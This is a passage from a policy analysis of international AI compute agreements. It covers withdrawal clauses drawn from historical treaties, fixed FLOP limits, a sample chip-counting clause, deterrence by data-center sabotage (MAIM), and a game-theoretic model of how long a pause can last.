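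Real governments don't always calculate this way, as the last years of New START suggest. Still, the parties to a ten-year compute agreement would do well to decide by the fourth year whether to renew it.

A long notice period should make sudden, opportunistic exits less likely, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020). It can also outlast the government that gives notice. The Paris climate agreement barred members from leaving for three years and then required a year's notice. Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election (Huikuri, 2023). The United States was out for 107 days. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year bar had passed, so leaving took a year.

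The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it with one day to run. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and declared its withdrawal effective the next day. A compute agreement should provide that the full notice period starts again if a party revives a suspended notice.

States sometimes give notice of withdrawal as a bargaining move. Wu (2024), who examined 473 investment treaties, argues that states whose bargaining power has grown can threaten to withdraw to demand reform. China could do the same once it no longer needed foreign chips. A scheduled review would at least give it a less disruptive way to ask for a higher cap.

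### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty fixed battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. In return for Japan's acceptance, the other two agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

The negotiators based the ratio largely on existing fleets, which gave each country a reason to have more ships counted. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship that the Americans wanted to treat as unfinished. It succeeded, but the United States then completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

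The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of cruisers, so countries competed by building more of them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits on cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy stayed outside these limits, so the London treaty included an escalator clause, which let a member exceed its limit if it thought an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security. The member first had to tell the others how much it would build and why, and they could then build proportionately more.

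The escalator clause dealt with countries outside the treaty, but Japan was a member that no longer accepted its ratio. Its navy had resented the 1930 terms, and by 1934 its government was demanding equality. The Washington treaty would continue past the end of 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Under its terms, one member's notice ended the treaty for all members. Japan walked out of the follow-up conference in January 1936.

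Two years' notice gave the other powers a warning, but it also gave Japan time to prepare. Its designers had started work in 1934 on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The limit was then 35,000 tons, but designing a larger ship broke no rule. The navy began building it in November 1937, less than a year after the limits ended. A compute agreement could leave a similar gap if it let a state order machines and design data centers during the notice period.

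The United States, Britain and France had meanwhile signed a new treaty in 1936 with a broader escalator clause. In early 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, so the three countries used the clause to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. The clause let them respond without abandoning the treaty, but they had to guess how high to set the new limit, and they guessed much too low. They did not learn the *Yamato*'s true size until well into the war.

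Better clauses might not have kept Japan in the naval treaties. It had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and its leaders wanted freedom to expand. They also misjudged how Japan would fare without a treaty. American shipyards could outbuild Japan's by far more than the 5 to 3 ratio the treaties set for battleships. A review clause could have offered Japan a somewhat better ratio, but the United States and Britain had little reason to grant equality. The treaties did prevent a battleship race for about 14 years.

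### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, lifted sanctions in return for limits on uranium enrichment. Its terms ended in stages:

| Term | Due to end |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms sales | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile work | October 2023 |
| Power to restore UN sanctions automatically | October 2025 |
| Main limit on centrifuge numbers | January 2026 |
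| Caps on the amount and enrichment level of uranium | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium mills | 2041 |

The terms were set to expire in stages because Iran would not accept permanent limits, and because the long monitoring would have given warning after the caps ended. But the automatic penalty was due to lapse more than five years before the caps it protected.

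That penalty, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of a veto in the UN Security Council. Any participant could report serious non-compliance. After 30 days the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. So Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from the sanctions. Iran said it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

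The United States was the first party to leave the Iran nuclear deal, which had no withdrawal clause or notice period. Trump pulled out in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran within its main limits. He objected, among other things, to the expiry dates. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt) uses the deal as an example of an agreement that a later government may not honor. The snapback clause, which allowed UN sanctions to be restored, could not help Iran because it punished only Iran's violations.

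Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Most Council members said a state that had left the deal could not use snapback, and the attempt failed. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and cut back inspections. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month.

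Britain, France and Germany could have used snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran years before they did. They held back partly because it would have ended what remained of the deal. The approaching expiry of the snapback power forced a decision that Iran's violations alone had not. The three countries offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspections and resumed talks, then triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power was due to lapse. UN sanctions returned on 28 September.

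The sanctions returned automatically, but enforcing them still depended on the Council, which had to agree by consensus on the experts who would monitor them and never did. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the monitoring mandate, arguing that all UN measures against Iran had already ended (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Eleven of the Council's 15 members had voted for the extension. In June, Western and Arab governments had called on all UN members to apply the sanctions fully (Arab News, 2026, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*).

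The sanctions did not bring back the limits of 2015 either. The United States and Iran fought for more than three months in 2026 before signing a memorandum on 14 June that opened 60 days of talks (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026). On 9 September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran told the agency in November that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

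Drafters of a compute agreement can correct several of these faults. An automatic penalty should last as long as the limits it protects and come in steps small enough that governments would use them. It should apply to both sides, and a state that has left the agreement should lose the right to invoke it. Each government should be able to impose the penalty alone, because China could veto any UN penalty for its own breaches but could not stop the United States from raising an American cap.

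### Why a fixed FLOP limit loosens

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, cites a 2024 estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued,

value of a run in today's terms = its FLOP × 3^years

The table applies this to the draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

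| Years after signing | What a run at the fixed limit is worth in today's terms | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After a little over four years, 10^22 FLOP would achieve what 10^24 does now. Even the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored could perform 10^22 FLOP within weeks, so the permitted cluster size would have to fall too.

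An automatic cut could keep pace with steady progress, but only if the negotiators chose the right rate. If they divided the limit by three each year when progress called for dividing it by two, the limit would be about five times too strict after four years. If progress called for dividing it by four, the limit would be about three times too loose. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft's ban on some AI research should slow such progress, which makes the right rate even harder to predict.

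### Caps that reward building factories

A cap on chip stocks that rises with each side's manufacturing capacity might give a growing rival less reason to leave, but it would also reward the rival for building fabs, or chip factories. Suppose a state may add half as many chips each year as its factories could make. A new fab with a capacity of 400,000 H100-equivalents a year would raise the state's annual allowance by 200,000 and leave it with spare capacity of 200,000 for a breakout. The other state would have the same incentive, so the agreement could drive a race to build fabs.

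A cap that rises by a fixed amount each year avoids this, because building an extra fab doesn't raise the cap. If the schedule proves too slow, the rival can ask for a higher cap at a review. It could still build fabs to strengthen its position in those talks, so a limit on fab capacity would help here too.

### How the MIRI draft handles change

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body tests permitted models to see whether the thresholds need to change. Its director can change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. The council can amend the agreement itself only by consensus, and it must hold a review conference every three years.

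These rules protect both powers from an overzealous director, but they favor whichever state benefits from better algorithms, because it can veto every cut while the fixed limit loosens in effect as algorithms improve. The drafters could instead borrow from snapback and let an emergency cut stand for a year unless both countries voted to lift it. Washington and Beijing would then have to trust the director more, and they might refuse.

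The draft has no end date. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, under supervision. MIRI's *Summary* calls this "a process for orderly withdrawal".

A state that leaves because it wants more compute is unlikely to dismantle its chip industry first. If it refused to, the others would at least get an early, unmistakable warning. By Meyer's reasoning, China would also demand major concessions for accepting such terms, or reject them. The draft acknowledges that barriers to exit are hard to enforce and cites North Korea. It mentions stronger options, including chips that stop working without foreign approval, as under Plan A, but both sides would have to build these in before either wanted to leave.

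### A sample clause

The clause below is for an agreement that lets each side add 2 million H100-equivalents a year. It follows the earlier invented example, in which the rival's factories make 0.8 million and supply leverage ends when they reach 1.5 million.

1. Every three months, inspectors count the AI chips that each state's packaging plants have finished and the processors waiting for packaging. They rate each chip at the highest speed its hardware could reach.
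2. This clause takes effect when the rival's output over four quarters passes 1 million H100-equivalents.
3. Within 30 days, both states admit permanent inspectors to all their packaging plants and begin talks on the caps.
4. From then on, if one state exceeds its cap, the other may raise its own cap by the confirmed excess. This replaces any penalty that relies on withholding chips.
5. Higher output does not raise a state's cap. The scheduled yearly increase takes effect only after inspectors have completed that year's count.
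6. If inspectors cannot complete a count, their own best estimate decides whether the clause takes effect.
7. If the talks fail, the existing schedule continues for two years. A state that is blocking inspectors cannot use the fourth rule.

If output grows by 80% a year, the clause takes effect after about five months, about eight months before the supplier's leverage ends, so the supplier can still withhold something while inspectors start work. The rival gets access to the supplier's packaging plants and a scheduled increase that depends on accurate counting rather than on new fabs.

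Suppose the rival makes 1.2 million chips but declares 0.95 million and blocks the full count, and that the inspectors' own estimates have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 10%. Their estimate would exceed 1 million about 95% of the time, and the clause would take effect. The clause would also take effect about 30% of the time for an honest state that made 0.95 million chips. This false alarm rate is tolerable when the result is more inspection and new talks.

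The estimate would be a poor basis for raising a cap. If a penalty required an estimate above 1.2 million, an honest state would be penalized less than 1% of the time, but the cheater would escape about half the time. The fourth rule therefore requires a confirmed excess, and the estimate only gives inspectors access.

The rival could also use subtler methods, such as leaving processors unpackaged until after a count, which is why the first rule includes unpackaged processors. It could use software to slow its chips during testing and restore their speed later, so inspectors need to examine the hardware. It could label AI chips as processors for cars, or package them in a friendly third country. The current draft of the clause does not cover chips packaged abroad unless that country also admits inspectors.

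The supplier could misreport too, by exaggerating the rival's output to bring in inspectors early. The estimate should therefore come from a joint team that shows both governments its method. If the two halves of the team disagree, the drafters could use the average of their figures, but this would give each side a reason to push its own figure to an extreme. Limiting how far either figure can move from the previous quarter's would reduce that incentive, but it would also make the estimate slower to reflect a real surge.

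## Whether a threat of sabotage can replace a supply cutoff

A state that can no longer withhold chips from a rival may still be able to damage the data centers that use them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers may soon deter each other by threatening such sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

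### How MAIM would deter a bid for dominance

The argument starts from what a state would fear if its rival alone had superintelligence. The rival might quickly develop weapons that nobody could resist, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. No promise of good behavior would reassure the threatened state enough, so it would rather disable the rival's project than wait. The rival can foresee this, so it has reason not to rush for dominance.

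Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder that runs from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to threats against other things the rival values. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to build data centers away from cities, accept inspections and discuss which projects would provoke sabotage. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

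Unlike a supply cutoff, a threat of sabotage requires no trade between the two states. Either state can also make it. China has few chips to withhold from the United States, but it could sabotage American data centers.

### Threats outside an agreement and responses inside one

MAIM can start without a treaty, in which case each government decides for itself what it will not tolerate, how much evidence it needs and how to respond. An agreement could instead define the violations, specify who confirms them and authorize specific responses. MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A both do this in some form.

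The same act of sabotage could have very different consequences depending on whether the target state had consented to it in advance. A state that has consented to a limited response to a confirmed breach has less reason to treat that response as the start of a war. It might still fight back, or withdraw its consent once it was strong enough.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect unilateral threats to develop into an agreement. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt to AI development without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the threat of sabotage as a form of governance in its own right, one that may arise by default. This arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's AI program and could sabotage it.

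### Which act would trigger a response

Hendrycks and his colleagues prefer to set the trigger at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as a government could react. AI systems also take over research gradually, so a developer could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

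Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a military response, yet nobody has used one to shut down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can automate its research in private, whereas everyone would notice a blackout.

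In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could see the danger in time. Chips and data centers are fairly visible, but better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold also worries about false alarms. For example, China might buy chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake the purchase for a rush to build superintelligence. Progress could come too fast for spies to follow, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying closely enough to measure a rival's progress could also mean stealing its methods, which would speed up the race.

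Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not show that MAIM would work.

A compute cap would supply a clearer trigger. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, at something outsiders can monitor, such as advanced chip factories or the amount of compute a state gathers in data centers. But an earlier trigger makes the threat harder to believe. A government might risk a war to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance, but it is much less likely to risk one because inspectors counted 1.4 million chips under a cap of 1.3 million.

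### How much delay sabotage could cause

Damage to part of a rival's compute may delay a training run by less than one would expect. If a run needs 100 days and loses a share *s* of its chips at the start,

new length = 100 days / (1 − s)

Losing 11% of the chips lengthens the run to 112 days, and losing half lengthens it to 200. Developers can also restart an interrupted run from a saved copy, so MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI development without stopping it. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

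Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Protecting them would take time and money that a developer in a race wants to spend on research. They also think MAIM only has to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

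The length of the delay also depends on how fast the rival can replace what it loses:

replacement time = chips lost / chips added per year

In the earlier invented example, the rival adds 2 million H100-equivalents a year and makes 0.8 million of them at home. If sabotage destroyed 1 million, the rival could replace them in six months. If the supplier also cut off foreign chips, replacing them would take 15 months. Once the rival's own factories made 2 million a year, replacing them would take six months even with a cutoff. Sabotage therefore doesn't depend on selling chips, but it too becomes less effective as the rival's chip industry grows. Destroying the chip factories would cause a longer delay but carry a far greater risk of war.

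### Iraq, Stuxnet and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq, before it began operating. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later, which defenders of the raid count as success. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 2006 that there was no evidence of any delay and that the raid may have sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. In a detailed 2011 study, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. By 1991 that program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War.

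Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates that it affected about 11% of the machines it could have reached. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. In 2013, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka concluded that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and that the operation may have helped Iran on balance.

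The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much larger, but estimates of how long they delayed Iran's nuclear program differed just as widely. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the Defense Intelligence Agency's early assessment, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collected the others.

| Who made the estimate | Date in 2025 | Delay |
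|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early assessment | June | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | "Many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June | "Matter of months" until Iran could enrich uranium again |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years |

The estimates differ partly because some are for rebuilding a nuclear program and others are for making one weapon. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that rebuilding a program can take much longer.

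A second war began in February 2026. Two months into it, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran could build a bomb in about a year, as they had the previous summer, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026). Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) reports that significant further damage would require destroying or removing Iran's enriched uranium, which could be enough for up to ten bombs.

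These strikes strengthen the case that force can destroy large facilities, but they do not show that it can destroy what a program has already produced. An AI developer produces a trained model, which can be copied and is far easier to hide than enriched uranium. Sabotage would therefore be most effective before a training run finishes, but that is also when the evidence of a breach is weakest.

As with supply controls, even a short delay matters more in AI than in nuclear weapons, because training compute grows so fast. The Iraq and Iran cases provide some evidence about delay, but almost none about how two nuclear powers like the United States and China would behave, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

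### Whether the rival would believe it

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected to MAIM in 2025, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He also expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would justify starting a war.

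Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim of covert sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require the victim to know, because the risk of losing a project discourages a developer whoever the saboteur is. This may be true in a race, but it is less true under an agreement, because a rival that blames faulty equipment for a ruined training run has no reason to return to its compute cap.

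In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains preventive war, questions the fear behind MAIM. He argues that even very advanced AI probably could not disarm a country that had deployed its nuclear forces well, because the country could hide and move its weapons and an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Leaders who accept this have less reason to attack a rival's AI project, and their threats to do so become less believable. Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

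Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads in AI. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence at 70%. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%. These figures are personal judgments, and the three steps may not be as independent as multiplying them assumes. Still, a 25% chance is weak support for an agreement that has nothing else to rely on.

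### Why a fading threat invites an early attack

Mazarr points out that a rival with superintelligence may be able to block any further sabotage. The threat would then work only until the rival reached that point, which gives a worried government a reason to act before then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful breakout would cost the supplier 100 and an attack would cost it 20. If the supplier waits, it will learn whether the breakout is real. Let p be its present estimate of the chance of a breakout, and w the chance that it could still stop one after waiting. Attacking now is the cheaper choice when

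p × [(1 − w) × 100 + w × 20] > 20

If waiting would leave the supplier unable to stop the breakout (w = 0), it attacks once p exceeds 20%. If it would still have a 90% chance of stopping the breakout after waiting (w = 0.9), it attacks now only when p exceeds 71%. The same suspicion can therefore lead to war or to a request for an inspection, depending on how long the supplier will be able to respond.

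Powell's condition leads to the same conclusion. In the version of the invented bargain that held, the supplier could secure 60 today and the rival could secure 40 next year. A brief opportunity for sabotage would break that deal if it raised the supplier's 60 to 65. In the version that failed, the rival could secure 50 next year. A lasting ability to sabotage could make that deal hold by reducing the rival's 50 to 40.

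The RAND critics fear that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's program for signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a secret, heavily protected race would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* describes how MAIM could turn into that race. If developers learned to resist covert sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, and MAIM would become dangerously unstable.

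*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI industries resilient enough to survive an attack, so that attacking them is not worthwhile. Mazarr combines resilience with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects. Both proposals would make an early strike less tempting, but they would also remove sabotage as a penalty, so an agreement that relied on them would need another way to punish a breach.

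### When the threat helps inspectors and when it makes a rival hide

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this argument circular, because a government needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified. The government could instead threaten targets it can already see, including ordinary data centers, but MIRI expects states to resist such blackmail.

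Iran shows how an attack can cause inspectors to lose access. As of November 2026, the IAEA had not visited the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026), although Grossi had said in June 2026 that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

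Western governments accuse Iran of refusing to cooperate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation blames the victim of the attacks for their effects, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran had already reduced inspections in 2021, so the strikes don't fully explain its refusal. But a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to conceal what it has left.

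Whether a rival opens its data centers to inspectors or hides them depends on which choice makes an attack less likely. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that the supplier would find and sabotage a hidden site, but only a 5% chance that a false alarm would lead to sabotage of an open site that obeys the cap. The threat then gives the rival a reason to open its sites. But if the supplier might use the inspectors' list of sites to plan an attack, and this raises the risk to an open site to 40%, the rival is safer hiding.

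An agreement can encourage the rival to declare its sites by protecting declared sites from sabotage. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992 under a pledge not to attack them. A compute agreement could include a similar pledge and reserve sabotage for large, undeclared projects that a joint team has confirmed. The pledge would lapse for a site only if its owner expelled the inspectors or the team found a serious breach there.

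This would leave sabotage with a narrow role. In a large breakout, it might give the other side some extra months, provided that side had already decided how to use them. A modest excess of chips calls instead for a matching rise in the other side's cap, and sabotage could not stop a hidden cluster too small for anyone to find.

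## Testing year by year whether compliance still pays

A compute agreement can combine the threat of cutting off chip supplies, which weakens as the rival makes more of its own, with reciprocal caps, inspections, shared benefits and perhaps a narrow threat of sabotage. Even if each measure looks sound by itself, together they may be too weak in a year when the supply threat has mostly gone and its replacements are not yet working. Governments therefore have to assess the measures' combined effect, and reassess it as the rival's chip industry grows.

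### How long an agreement can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two states that agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader. Both keep doing safety research and adding chips, and either could secretly resume development.

Gan gives each state a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full control over what happens afterwards. The two states share control equally if both pause or both race.

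| What happens | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value to the state if so | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never responds | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

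Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitors would make about a secret advance, and w the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other state would then resume development too, because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays 0.6. A cheater therefore gets 1.0 if monitors find it in time and 3.2 if they don't. Complying pays when

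2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which simplifies to

mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

A 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to make complying the better choice, because complying is already worth most of what a successful breakout would bring. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 20% would take about four times as much monitoring.

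Each state pays 27m for monitoring. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so it will accept at most

m = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

or one finding every 18 months on average. The two conditions together give the critical window, the shortest response window that can support an agreement:

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

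### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice its six-month lag. Catching up would take longer than the lag because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

Installed compute doubles every six months during the pause. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner.

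| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both states prefer racing, which has a payoff of 1.0, to paying for the monitoring. The follower is still six months behind at that point, so the agreement can fail without the visible shift in strength on which Powell's condition is based.

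Several changes would move the date:

| Change | Catch-up time needed in months | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | It cannot start |
| Restarting development takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
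| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement works for as long as the model applies. A breakout started after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended.

A slow response shortens the agreement because each month the leader needs to restart is subtracted from the window. A two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader while both comply. In Gan's example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff for complying to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both states are willing to spend more on monitoring. Matching still helps if checking the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

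The cost of monitoring is unknown. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a low-tech alternative, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies and can read their messages, code and compute records. This might cost little because it would use monitoring systems the companies already run, but it would expose many secrets, and Gan's costs don't include that exposure.

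### When the rival has as much compute as the leader

Gan's most important result for a compute agreement is that a follower with as much compute as the leader is harder to deter. If it is still six months behind in capability, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, compared with 12 in the main example. It relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the critical window is 6.89 months, longer than the follower needs to catch up, so no agreement is possible even at the start. At half the cost, the window is 3.45 months and an agreement can begin.

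It would not last long. Gan's formula for a follower that relies only on its own research is

catch-up time = (12 / ln 2) × ln[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12) / k]

where L is the follower's lag in months, d is the month of the pause and k is its research capacity as a share of the leader's. With L = 6 and k = 1, catch-up time drops below 3.45 months after about five months. If monitoring cost a quarter of the baseline, the agreement would last about 18 months.

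Self-sufficiency removes the supply penalty and can also shorten the time in which any other response can work. Even if a supplier replaced that penalty with an equally harsh one, it might no longer have time to use it.

A larger lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in chips. At the baseline cost, an agreement can start if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, 7.3 months with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months with a quarter. McGuire puts China eight months behind, and MUFG's figures imply it has about a fifth of American compute. On those estimates, an agreement could start now, but not if China matched American compute and stayed eight months behind. The thresholds are somewhat generous because they leave out ideas that spread from the leader.

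If the two states are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement is then possible only if a short lead is of little use. Gan finds that no agreement could start at the baseline cost if a six-month lead were decisive. If a lead had to reach 12 months to be decisive, the agreement could last until month 12.4.

In Gan's scenario, states pause AI development but let compute grow, which shrinks the window. Capping chip stocks would prevent this. If both states' stocks stayed frozen, the same reasoning gives a follower with equal compute a constant catch-up time of about five months. That is too short to sustain the agreement at the baseline cost, but at half that cost the agreement would remain viable indefinitely. The cap would also have to hold during a breakout, so inspectors would need to count new chips as well as check training runs.

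### What Gan assumes and leaves out

The 18.9-month figure illustrates how the parts interact and does not predict how long a treaty would last. Gan says there is no evidence on which to base the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

In the model, a breakout counts as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The follower therefore gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead before then.

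The leader might cheat too, and Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may end at month 12.4. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the date falls to month 10.8.

A leader that fears catastrophe enough will not carry out its threat to race, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. This happens in the takeoff scenario that supplies Gan's technical inputs, where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, twice the 40% in the payoffs. The agreement becomes workable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and it stops working at month 10.4. In a milder version, where racing carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

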